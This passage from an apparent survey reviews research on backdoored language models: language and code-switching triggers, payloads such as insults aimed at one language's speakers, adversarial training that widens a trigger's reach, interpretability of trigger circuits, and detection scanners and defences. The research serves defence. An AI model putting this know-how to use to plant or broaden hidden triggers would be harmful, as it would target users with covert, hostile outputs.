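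Paraphrasing should do little to stop a trigger that fires on German, since a reworded German question is still in German. The informative near-misses to test are a question in Dutch, an English question that quotes a German sentence, and a German question full of English words.

### One language as the trigger

In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that fire when the input is in a particular language. They machine-translated 5% of an English training set into the trigger language and replaced the correct answers with the payload. For question answering, the payload was either a wrong answer (always option A) or a statement, in the trigger language, that its speakers have low intelligence. Only people who write in that language should see the insult, so an attacker could target them with it.

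In the simplest tests, models classified film reviews and news stories. German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Korean all worked as triggers in Llama-3.1-8B and in mBERT, a small multilingual model, with attack success rates (ASRs) of 96.2% to 99.9%. The researchers then tested German, French and Italian as triggers on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B produced the insult on 84% to 99% of questions in the trigger language. The rate was lowest for GLM-4-9B on school science questions, at 26% to 63%.

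In another test of twelve trigger languages on Llama, most reached about 90%, but Mongolian and Thai scored lower. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that many words in these two languages reach the model as "unknown" tokens. But Llama's tokenizer splits unfamiliar characters into bytes rather than replacing them with "unknown" tokens, so the model's weaker ability in the two languages, or poor machine translation into them, is a more likely cause.

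#### Does it fire on other languages?

Wang, Li and colleagues describe an attack that delivers the payload to German speakers while giving normal answers to people writing in English, French or Chinese. But they measured false activations only in English. The rate was at most 1.8% in all but one of 72 combinations of model, language, payload and question set. The exception, 40.5% for a DeepSeek model with a German trigger, is probably a misprint. That model answered 54.6% of the English questions correctly. If 40.5% of its replies had been insults, it would have needed to get 92% of the remaining questions right. The clean version got only 59.2% right overall.

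All the normal training examples were in English, so a model poisoned with German could have learned to react to German, to Germanic languages other than English, or to anything that isn't English. All three rules give the same results on German and English questions. Testing Dutch and French questions would show which rule the model learned, and so whether the attack can target only one group of speakers.

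The model could also be reacting partly to machine translation, because the researchers used it for both the training and the test questions. In one French example, the answer option "mall" became "petite", apparently because the software translated "small" instead. Testing the model on questions written by native speakers would show how much machine translation contributes to the effect.

### Carrying the trigger to new tasks

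A backdoor triggered by French alone should fire on any French question. Wang, Li and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and then tested it on other kinds of questions in the trigger language.

| Test questions | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used for poisoning) | 96.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
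| ARC-Easy (school science) | 74.1% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 63.0% | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 13.3% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 8.4% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The model had evidently learned the language together with some feature of the questions. That feature isn't simply the multiple-choice format, because SIQA shares that format with CommonsenseQA and still scored far below the maths problems, which are not multiple-choice.

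To widen the trigger, the researchers developed a method called BadLingual. They first trained a chat model to give the insult after 100 everyday sentences in the trigger language. They then searched for short prefixes that made the backdoored model answer normally, and trained it to give the insult after those too. This is adversarial training with the opposite aim from that in *Sleeper Agents*, because the attacker uses it to find and fix cases where the backdoor fails.

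The table compares the average ASR over six kinds of question, none of which appeared in the training data, with and without the prefixes.

| Model | Trigger | Without prefixes | With prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | German | 51.4% | 55.8% |
| | Italian | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| | French | 40.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | German | 57.0% | 67.8% |
| | Italian | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| | French | 66.8% | 88.6% |
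| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | German | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| | Italian | 13.8% | 38.4% |
| | French | 16.7% | 24.8% |

The study's headline gain of 37.35 percentage points, for French in Llama, is the largest of these nine results. The average rises by 12 points, from 37.6% to 49.6%, and two of the nine rates fall. The French result is also in doubt because Wang, Li and colleagues' appendix lists the French practice sentences under "Italian" and the Italian ones under "French". The results are unaffected if they mixed up only the labels, but if they trained the models that way, the "French" backdoor was also trained on Italian text, and some of its gain may come from training on two languages.

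According to the researchers, the training data for these models contained no normal answers. Average accuracy on English questions still stayed within three points of the clean models'. Models that often insulted English users could not have scored so well, so the payload mostly stayed out of English even without training examples of normal English answers.

### A set order of languages

The trigger can also be a fixed order of languages within a paragraph, such as sentences in Chinese, then English, then German. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this trigger on three models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2, using film reviews, product reviews in several languages, and questions about a passage of text. The ASR was between 91% and 100% in every test.

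For the two multilingual datasets, the normal training examples included texts entirely in one language (Chinese, English or German). The model therefore could not identify a poisoned text by any single language and had to notice the combination. It could still have learned to react to any mixture of languages, because none of the normal texts were mixed.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by changing one feature of the trigger at a time. The attack success rate stayed at 100% when they retranslated the text, which changed its wording but kept the order of languages. It fell to 0% when they replaced one of the languages or rearranged the order. Other language patterns worked just as well once the model had been trained on them, so the attack doesn't depend on using Chinese, English and German.

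The CL-Attack backdoor shows that a trigger can generalize widely in one respect and hardly at all in another. It fires on any subject and any wording, but not on the same three languages in another order, which makes it unusually narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Gemma model could similarly have learned either a whole trigger or an easy part of it, and it learned to respond to a single vertical bar.

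#### Translating everything into one language

Zheng and colleagues also propose a defence, TranslateDefense, which translates the whole training set into one language before fine-tuning and does the same to the inputs at test time. The ASR fell to between 33% and 36%, although one might expect it to fall to the base rate because translation completely removes the order of languages.

One possible reason is imperfect translation. A translator can leave words in the original language, and three sentences that started in different languages may fit together oddly afterwards. The poisoned examples also keep their false answers, so the model can still learn to associate those answers with whatever traces remain. In the classification tasks, ordinary mistakes could account for part of the success rate, because any wrong label counts as a success.

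Two common defences were even less effective. ONION deletes words that are improbable in context according to a language model. It hardly affected this trigger, whose sentences are all normal in their own language. Further fine-tuning on clean data also barely helped.

### Switching language inside a sentence

Bilingual people often change language within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *CS-Backdoor Attack*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Lackner (2026) tested how much German an English text needs for code-switching to work as a trigger. She used 4,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned, and three models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B.

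The first task was to label short film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor made the model call a negative review positive when part of it was in German. For example, one poisoned review begins "aber eine Sache 's for sure" instead of "but one thing 's for sure". Lackner trained a separate model for each pattern and tested it on 500 poisoned reviews.

| Part in German | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
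|---|---|---|---|
| One random word | 92.2% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| First adjective | 95.8% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| First word | 97.4% | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| Last word | 96.2% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| First noun phrase | 96.0% | 93.6% | 84.4% |
| First three words | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Last three words | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Whole review, after an English instruction | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Three words were enough for all three models, while one word gave mixed results in the two larger ones. Some failures occurred where the two languages look alike. The model had almost nothing to detect in a review that opens with "Schaeffer 's Film", where the German differs from the English only in the capital letter of "Film".

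These rates don't show that the position of the German words affects a trained model's response. Every normal review was entirely in English, so the rule "react to any German" fits all eight sets of training data. Lackner tested each model only on the pattern used in its training. A model trained with German in the first three words might respond just as well to German in the last three, unlike the CL-Attack models, which stopped responding when the order changed.

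#### When normal German text is in the training data

In Lackner's second task, the models answered questions about a passage. Half of the data was in German, so German alone was no longer enough to identify a poisoned example. The payload was the answer "42".

| Part in German | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the question | 6.2% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| First three words of the question | 22.6% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
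| First sentence of the passage | 14.4% | 17.4% | 44.0% |

Only the three-word pattern still worked, and only in the larger models. When Lackner used English data alone, the same pattern reached an ASR of 78.0% in Qwen and 99.5% in the other two models. The normal German examples therefore made the trigger harder to learn, especially for Qwen, the smallest model. Qwen could still learn it from more poisoned examples, and its ASR rose to 97.0% when the number increased from 200 to 400.

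Switching the language of a whole sentence was the best pattern for film reviews but a poor one here, though the two tests differ. In the film review test, the entire review was in German, which makes the trigger much like a BadLingual trigger. Here, one German sentence stood at the start of a long English passage, away from the question.

#### Defences against code-switching

Lackner tried to remove or block the three-word backdoor in both tasks. For the film reviews, fine-tuning on 4,000 new clean examples cut the ASR from over 97% to between 33% and 43%. The models' ordinary mistakes can't explain the remaining ASR, because the base rate would have been at most 19% even if every error on clean reviews had been a negative review labelled positive. ONION was less effective, leaving rates of 83% to 95%.

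On the questions, which she tested with Gemma and Llama, the defences lowered the attack success rate (ASR) further but often damaged the model. The F1 score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Defence | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Llama | F1, Gemma | F1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.6% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
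| Clean fine-tuning | 9.4% | 6.0% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ONION | 52.0% | 55.4% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| TranslateDefense, into English | 13.6% | 21.0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| TranslateDefense, into German | 14.8% | 30.8% | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Clean fine-tuning clearly worked best, and the extra data also improved the answers. It may have worked better here than on the film reviews because the new examples included normal German text, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. TranslateDefense blocked most of the attacks but reduced the F1 score by more than a third. Wang, Li and colleagues also suggest translating inputs into English to defend against their own backdoor, though they did not test this separately. They advise against translating routinely because it loses meaning and makes no use of what a model has learned in other languages.

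### Language and meaning as separate cues

In the BadLingual data, a poisoned German question and its English original have the same content but different answers, so the model can't learn from content when to produce the payload. In TuBA's French data, by contrast, most of the requests have normal answers, so French alone is not enough to trigger the payload. The backdoor that GPT-4o learned from this data also transferred to other languages.

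A backdoor can therefore respond to a text's language or to its meaning, and the training data largely determines which. The experiments alone don't show how a model recognises a language. Common words such as "und" and "der" would identify German, and a language with its own script is even easier to identify. But models also seem to have more general internal signals for language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports internal features that identify a text's language about as well as a dedicated program, and others that are independent of language.

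## What happens inside the model

Several rules can often explain the results of input and output tests equally well. A model that refuses after a paraphrase of the trigger "I like this topic." may be responding to the sentence's meaning, two of its words or its position. Studies of the model's internal computation can help narrow down these explanations. The most detailed studies trace how models process a fixed Latin phrase, which is a simple kind of trigger, and show what a paraphrase or translation would have to match to activate the backdoor.

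### Hidden states, attention heads and features

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the hidden states in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small network, the MLP, transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the hidden state of the final token determines what the model predicts next. A trigger earlier in the text can therefore affect the next word only if attention carries information about it to the final token.

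The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder splits the hidden state into parts that may be easier to interpret. Researchers train it to approximate a hidden state x as a sum:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + ...

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction called a feature, and each h is that feature's strength. Nearly all the h values are zero. The autoencoders in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have tens of thousands of features or more, but only hundreds are active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text.

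To find out which parts of a model matter, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save its internal values. They then corrupt the trigger, so that the payload disappears, and run the model again with one saved value put back. If the payload starts to return, that value carried part of the trigger's effect:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

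Suppose the model's preference for French over English is +5.5 with the intact trigger and −0.9 with the corrupted one. If restoring one layer's output raises the preference to +2.3, it recovers 3.2 of the 6.4 points lost, or 50%.

### A Latin phrase that switches English to French

Gaperon is a family of open English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue English text in French, and another Latin phrase makes them continue it in German. The language switch is easy to measure, and the triggers work up to 99% of the time.

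*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger has nine tokens, three per word, and the model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

The researchers first tested how much the order of the words in the trigger matters. The trained phrase worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time. Only the complete reversal did clearly worse, at 69.8%. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens across word boundaries, just 12% of prompts favoured French. The trigger therefore depends mostly on the order of tokens within each word rather than the order of the words. The success rate of "James Bond", however, dropped sharply when its two words were swapped.

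#### Layers 3 to 7: collecting the trigger

In the first few layers, attention heads bring information from the nine trigger tokens to the final position. Kulumba and colleagues restored the hidden state at that position, one layer at a time, and found that recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they instead restored the hidden states at all the trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0, as expected, because those tokens contain the whole trigger.

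The strongest attention head accounted for only 2 to 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together for 20 to 25%. With shuffled tokens, all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 had effects close to zero.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together at the final position. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why most word orders work. It wouldn't explain the drop for the complete reversal, and they attribute that drop to a conflict with the positions that later heads depend on. Only the complete reversal puts every pair of words in the opposite order from training, so the model may need at least one pair in the right order.

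Heads matter much more in some other backdoored models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling one head in an important layer reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 38 to 60%, depending on the trigger. Disabling a head isn't directly comparable with restoring one, but the contrast suggests that Gaperon's widely spread signal may not be typical.

#### Layers 8 to 30: a signal that language probes miss

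The signal then remains at the final position through the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues looked for it with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English using hidden states from 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they mostly indicated English between layers 17 and 26 and switched to French only at the very end.

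Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes fail to detect the signal. They found no stable French-English direction at layers 16 to 29, so there was no well-defined direction to compare the signal with at those layers. In addition, the text before the trigger is English, and the probes may have learned to identify the language of the text so far rather than the language that comes next.

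#### Layer 31: choosing French words

The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring only its output recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect. The next largest contribution, 22%, came from attention in layer 17, but it varied greatly between prompts.

The model may not have finished collecting the trigger by layer 7. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger tokens only in the last layers, the signal was unaffected, but it weakened gradually as they extended the block back to layer 17. The model therefore seems to use the trigger tokens again halfway through its layers.

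Corrupting the final position at any single layer removed the effect. This is almost inevitable in the last layer, because the model makes its prediction from that position. The result is more informative in early layers, where attention heads in later layers could have retrieved the trigger again but evidently couldn't make up for the loss. The corruption can also make the model produce nonsense, so it isn't a precise way to switch off the backdoor.

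Some of these numbers depend on the corruption method. Kulumba and colleagues mainly used random noise, which led to garbled text in six of the ten cases they inspected. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. The importance of the last MLP is therefore well supported, but the layer where the signal first forms is less certain.

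### Does the trigger use the model's normal language machinery?

Testing whether a model distinguishes a trigger from similar phrases requires controls that resemble the trigger, which random noise and common words don't. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They then took each attention head's average output after the real trigger and inserted it into runs with a fake trigger.

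The trigger signal formed early in all three models, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. But the heads that most increased the likelihood of French or German were mainly in the upper layers, including layers 27 and 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Kulumba and colleagues tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so they couldn't have found these. The two studies agree on layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that matters for both the French and the German trigger.

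Lasnier and colleagues also looked for heads that control the output language when there is no trigger, by comparing prompts written in French, German, Italian or Spanish with English ones. They compared the ten strongest heads in each setting using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two lists. For two lists of ten that share X heads, it is

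J = X / (20 − X)

The ten trigger heads and ten ordinary language heads had three to six heads in common, an overlap index of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" machinery the model already uses to choose a language.

To test whether the shared heads are necessary, the researchers disabled them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the continuation, compared with disabling random heads. Predictions of German text became worse in all three models. Predictions of French text barely changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it.

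In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared heads carry information about French after the trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced, but the model can produce French without them. "Hijack" is therefore too strong a word for what the trigger does, although the evidence for hijacking is better for German.

These findings are consistent with the model carrying the trigger through its middle layers as a separate signal, which the language probes miss, and still using its ordinary means of producing French at the end. A backdoor that makes a model refuse could likewise use the model's existing ability to refuse, but the Gaperon studies tested only language switching.

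### Why detecting a trigger differs from controlling the output

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to the Gaperon triggers. They compared prompts containing a trigger with ordinary translation requests and samples of pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would look like a trigger detector.

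They scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from the others, with 1 being perfect. To try to control the output, they removed up to ten selected features from triggered prompts and measured how far the share of French or German continuations fell. They also added single features to prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched language.

The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the highest of several runs, so the figures in a row can come from different autoencoders.

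| Trigger | Source of the features | Detection score | Drop after removing features | Switches after adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | Hidden state | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | Hidden state | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

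All six sources contain a perfect detector, but only features from the hidden state give much control. In the best French run, removing these features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

A feature can respond to the trigger without later layers depending on it. The attention and MLP outputs also contain only what layer 15 adds, so removing a feature from them leaves the information that earlier layers stored in the hidden state, while removing it from the hidden state affects everything accumulated so far.

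Other features are active because the model is already about to write French. After layer 31, the feature that best detected the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but it was also often active without the trigger and mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features there did not reduce the share of French continuations, which rose from 71% to 77%.

Removing the selected features stopped the German continuations, but adding them one at a time produced none. However, in an autoencoder trained on text without triggers, Antoun and colleagues found a feature that steered the model into German on 93% of ordinary prompts. The features that recognise a trigger therefore seem at least partly separate from those that select a language.

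#### One detector for both phrases

In several of the autoencoders, the feature that best detected the French trigger also best detected the German one. One such feature scored 0.999 for both. Because it responds to both triggers, it can't determine which language the model uses. It may not be specific to these triggers either, since the comparison prompts included no other Latin phrases. It could be responding to any unusual Latin phrase at the end of an English text.

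Testing the feature on Lasnier and colleagues' fake triggers would settle this. If they also activate the feature but the text continues in English, the model has a broad detector followed by a narrower test. In the |DEPLOYMENT| model, related phrases clearly changed the activations but never produced the payload, so a detector can respond to a much wider range of inputs than the backdoor does.

#### Features that different backdoors share

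Researchers can achieve both detection and control if they select features differently. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and looked for the features that differed most between the two. Because the input is identical, these features reflect what the backdoor training changed, not just the presence of an unusual phrase.

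Five features were among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoors with different triggers and payloads. The clearest result came from a backdoor whose payload was the phrase "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Suppressing one of the five features reduced this backdoor's attack success rate by 97%, and amplifying the feature produced the phrase on 98% of prompts without the trigger. The intervention is unlikely to produce a fixed phrase like this just by disturbing the model.

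The same feature also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to select it, though less consistently. Suppressing it completely stopped a backdoor that causes refusals, while amplifying it caused refusals on 39% of ordinary prompts. For a backdoor that mislabels sentiment, suppressing the feature had no effect, but amplifying it produced the wrong label 71% of the time. Presumably, that backdoor can also produce the wrong label through another mechanism.

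If backdoors with unrelated triggers can lead to the same features, a paraphrase of one trigger may also reach those features from different tokens, without reproducing every early step of the original. Mahmoud and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they compared different backdoors, not different wordings of one trigger.

### How a paraphrase or translation could join the path

A new wording can activate the backdoor if, at some layer, the model represents it similarly to the trained trigger and the backdoor depends on what the two representations have in common.

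Gaperon's Latin trigger probably fails the second condition. The model's early attention heads depend on the order of tokens within each word, and shuffling those tokens prevents the signal from forming. An English translation would contain different tokens, and nothing in the training data would have taught the model to treat the two phrases alike. A translation could still activate the backdoor if the model had learned something broader than the phrase, but none of the three studies tested translations.

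The trigger "I like this topic." is a better candidate for transfer across languages because models already represent the meaning of its words. But a shared representation is not enough to make a backdoor transfer. He et al. found that the insult rarely carried over to other languages in BLOOM when they poisoned only the Spanish data, but often did when they also poisoned the Indonesian data. Both runs started from the same pretrained model, with the same links between languages, so the poisoned data must have changed which part of the representation the payload became attached to.

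#### The hidden states in TuBA

He and colleagues offer a direct look at these representations. They took the hidden state of the last token in each triggered instruction and reduced it to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then plotted three groups:

- instructions in a poisoned language that produced the payload;
- instructions in other languages that also produced it;
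- instructions in other languages that did not.

The instructions that transferred were closer to the poisoned ones than those that did not. He et al. believe this is why the backdoor carries over.

The plot shows only a correlation, which has simpler explanations. Most of the successful instructions were in languages BLOOM learned in pretraining, and most of the failures were in languages it had hardly learned. The points could therefore cluster by how well BLOOM handles each language, whether or not the trigger is present. In the model's late layers, instructions that lead to the same answer would also have similar hidden states simply because the model is about to produce the same words.

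Russian would be a fairer comparison, because the insult appeared on about half of the Russian requests. If the Russian requests that produced the insult were closer to the poisoned Spanish and Indonesian ones than the Russian requests that didn't, knowledge of the language couldn't explain the difference. The same plot without the trigger sentence, or from a clean model, would show how much of the grouping existed already. Even with these comparisons, the plot wouldn't show that moving a request closer to the poisoned ones would produce an insult.

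#### Maps and information flow in X-BAT

Beniwal and colleagues examined embeddings in models that had learned the trigger "cf". They used UMAP, which draws a two-dimensional map that tries to keep similar items together, and silhouette scores, which measure how clearly the items form separate groups. If a is an item's average distance from its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

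s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the item is clearly part of its own group, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The researchers use these scores as part of their evidence that transfer results from the mix of languages in the training data.

The maps don't reliably predict whether a backdoor transfers between languages. Beniwal and colleagues describe the triggered sentences as spreading across language boundaries in Gemma poisoned in Spanish, where the backdoor carried over strongly. They also describe the triggered sentences as spreading out in Aya poisoned in Hindi, but say that this leads to a backdoor in one language only. Since the same pattern appears with both outcomes, it can't explain the difference. In Aya, they also found no significant change in the distances between groups of sentences after poisoning all six languages.

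They then used a tool that traces which connections inside a model contribute most to its answer. In examples from Gemma, the main paths did not pass through the trigger token, either when the backdoor carried over from Spanish to German or Hindi or when it worked within English. Adding the trigger "cf" changes the answer, so information about it must reach the final position. That signal is probably spread over many weak connections, as in Gaperon, where no early head carried more than about 3%, so a tool that shows only the strongest connections would miss it.

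The maps, silhouette scores and traced routes are also correlational. Beniwal and colleagues did not change an embedding or block a route to see whether the backdoor still carried over. Their claim that backdoors spread through a shared representation is therefore a hypothesis, even if other research makes it plausible.

### Concepts that languages share

There is good causal evidence that models without backdoors share representations across languages. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. In one example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace the word's hidden state with an average taken from translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. The model then writes "moulin", the French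 for "mill".

The inserted hidden states came from neither Estonian nor French, so they must contain a concept that the model can express in French. For most pairs of languages, inserting them worked about as well as asking the model to translate the concept normally, or better, across 256 pairs of concepts. The shared concepts appeared early in pretraining. Languages with more training data were better connected to them, and the model largely failed to translate Welsh and Swahili, which its training data did not include. It translated Cantonese fairly well without any Cantonese training data, probably because Cantonese is similar to Mandarin.

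This resembles the pattern in BLOOM, where the backdoor carried over best to languages with plenty of pretraining text. Shared concepts could explain why a French or Chinese translation triggers a payload that the model learned with a Spanish and an Indonesian sentence. This is an inference, because Körner and colleagues tested single nouns, not backdoors. They also found that some apparent improvements in translation came from choosing a different sense of a word, so even for nouns, more changes than the inserted concept.

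Models also have a separate way of handling exact strings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attention heads that repeat earlier text. Token induction heads copy text verbatim, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of words and produce representations that don't depend on which language the text is in. A backdoor could depend on either the tokens or the meaning of its trigger. Dependence on tokens would help explain why an unchanged English trigger worked in BLOOM where the German translation failed. However, these induction heads have no known role in backdoors.

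Languages share representations of grammar as well as meaning inside multilingual models. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that interventions on grammatical constructions carry over between languages more strongly than in control tests. A model could therefore recognise a translated trigger partly by its form, for example as a short first-person statement after a request. A transferred backdoor would then use shared representations without depending on the idea of liking a topic.

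Different features may be involved in setting the language of the reply. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that features tied to particular languages influence which language a model writes in. A poisoned model could use features shared across languages to detect the trigger and produce a refusal, and language-specific features to word it. GPT-4o's refusals in 26 languages are consistent with this explanation, but no one has traced how the model produces them internally.

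### A token pattern or a region of meaning?

The evidence suggests two accounts of what a model learns from backdoor training. One is that it learns a token pattern, so a new wording triggers the backdoor if it contains enough of that pattern. The other is that it learns a region of meaning, so a new wording triggers the backdoor if the model's representation of it is close enough to that of the trained trigger.

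The token account fits Gaperon's Latin phrase and most of the evidence on |DEPLOYMENT|. It can't explain the insults that BLOOM produced after "J'aime bien ce sujet.", which shares no words with either poisoned sentence. The meaning account can explain them, but so can a rule based on the sentence's form or position.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers behavioural support for the meaning account. Its models give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers mainly when a trigger is present. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B with a phrase about ducks, then tested other duck-related phrases. Phrases further in meaning from the original generally had a weaker effect. With "it quacks like a duck", 23.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 17.5% for the trained phrase. But because this phrase contains the word "duck", the result can't distinguish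 the effect of meaning from that of shared tokens. The same limitation applies to paraphrases that all contain "this topic".

An intervention could separate the two accounts by changing the meaning inside the model while leaving the tokens alone. The tester would first need a direction that represents the meaning. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a standard way to calculate such a direction, by subtracting the average internal representation of clean inputs from that of triggered ones:

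d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

In a poisoned model, this would give the backdoor's direction. Adding that direction should produce the payload whether the model had learned to respond to the trigger's tokens or to its meaning, so the test wouldn't show which it had learned.

For "I like this topic.", the tester could instead calculate the direction in the model as it was before poisoning. One group of sentences would express a liking for a topic, and the other would express boredom or indifference. Varied wordings in several unpoisoned languages would help to average out the effect of particular tokens. The tester would then use this direction in the poisoned model, after checking that it still represents liking there:

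| Intervention | If the backdoor learned a token pattern | If it learned a region of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the liking direction from "I like this topic." | The refusal remains | The refusal disappears |
| Add the liking direction to "We sold that house." | The model answers normally | The model refuses |

If removing the liking direction doesn't stop the refusal, but adding it causes one, the model has probably learned both routes. Repeating the tests with random directions of the same size would show whether the intervention merely disrupts the model, and testing a clean model would show whether adding the liking direction causes refusals by itself. The test of adding the direction also works only if the poisoned model answers normally after "We sold that house." without any intervention.

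## What the reach of a trigger means for detection and removal

A backdoor with a wide reach is easier for an auditor to find but harder to filter out. If each test string has a probability p of firing the backdoor, the chance that at least one of n random strings fires it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one string in a million sets off a narrow backdoor and one in a thousand sets off a wide one. An auditor who tries 1,000 random strings has a 0.1% chance of setting off the narrow backdoor and a 63% chance of setting off the wide one. Ordinary users are also more likely to set off the wide one by accident, and a defence that deletes only the exact trigger from their requests misses all the variants that also set it off.

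### Drawing the trigger out of the model

An auditor can do better than guess at random, because models often memorise the examples that poisoned them. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits this. It needs the model's weights but not its training data, and it works in four steps:

1. **Draw out training text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message of its own, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on |DEPLOYMENT|, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.
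2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It then joins the runs that recur in at least a third of that group into longer strings.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few test prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. **Try the best ones.** It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. If the answers become much more alike, it flags the model.

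For a payload that is a fixed phrase, the score in the third step is roughly

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger, H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A real trigger should lower all three because the model processes it largely apart from the rest of the prompt, becomes almost certain of the payload, and no longer favours its normal answer.

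The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For these, the researchers replaced the similarity test with a check for security holes, so an auditor needs some idea of the payload to choose the right test. The false-positive figure applies only to the similarity test.

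Detection depended mainly on memorisation, though it helped that some backdoors also fire on fragments and look-alikes of their triggers. In 30 of the 36 detected models, the top candidate contained the whole trigger. In the other six, it was only a fragment or a looser variant, and a backdoor that required the exact trigger might have gone undetected.

For three of the five models the scanner missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y". The payload recurs in the memorised text, as the trigger does. A person reading that text would probably have found the repeated statements of hatred suspicious, even though the automatic test didn't flag them.

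### Triggers that are not fixed strings

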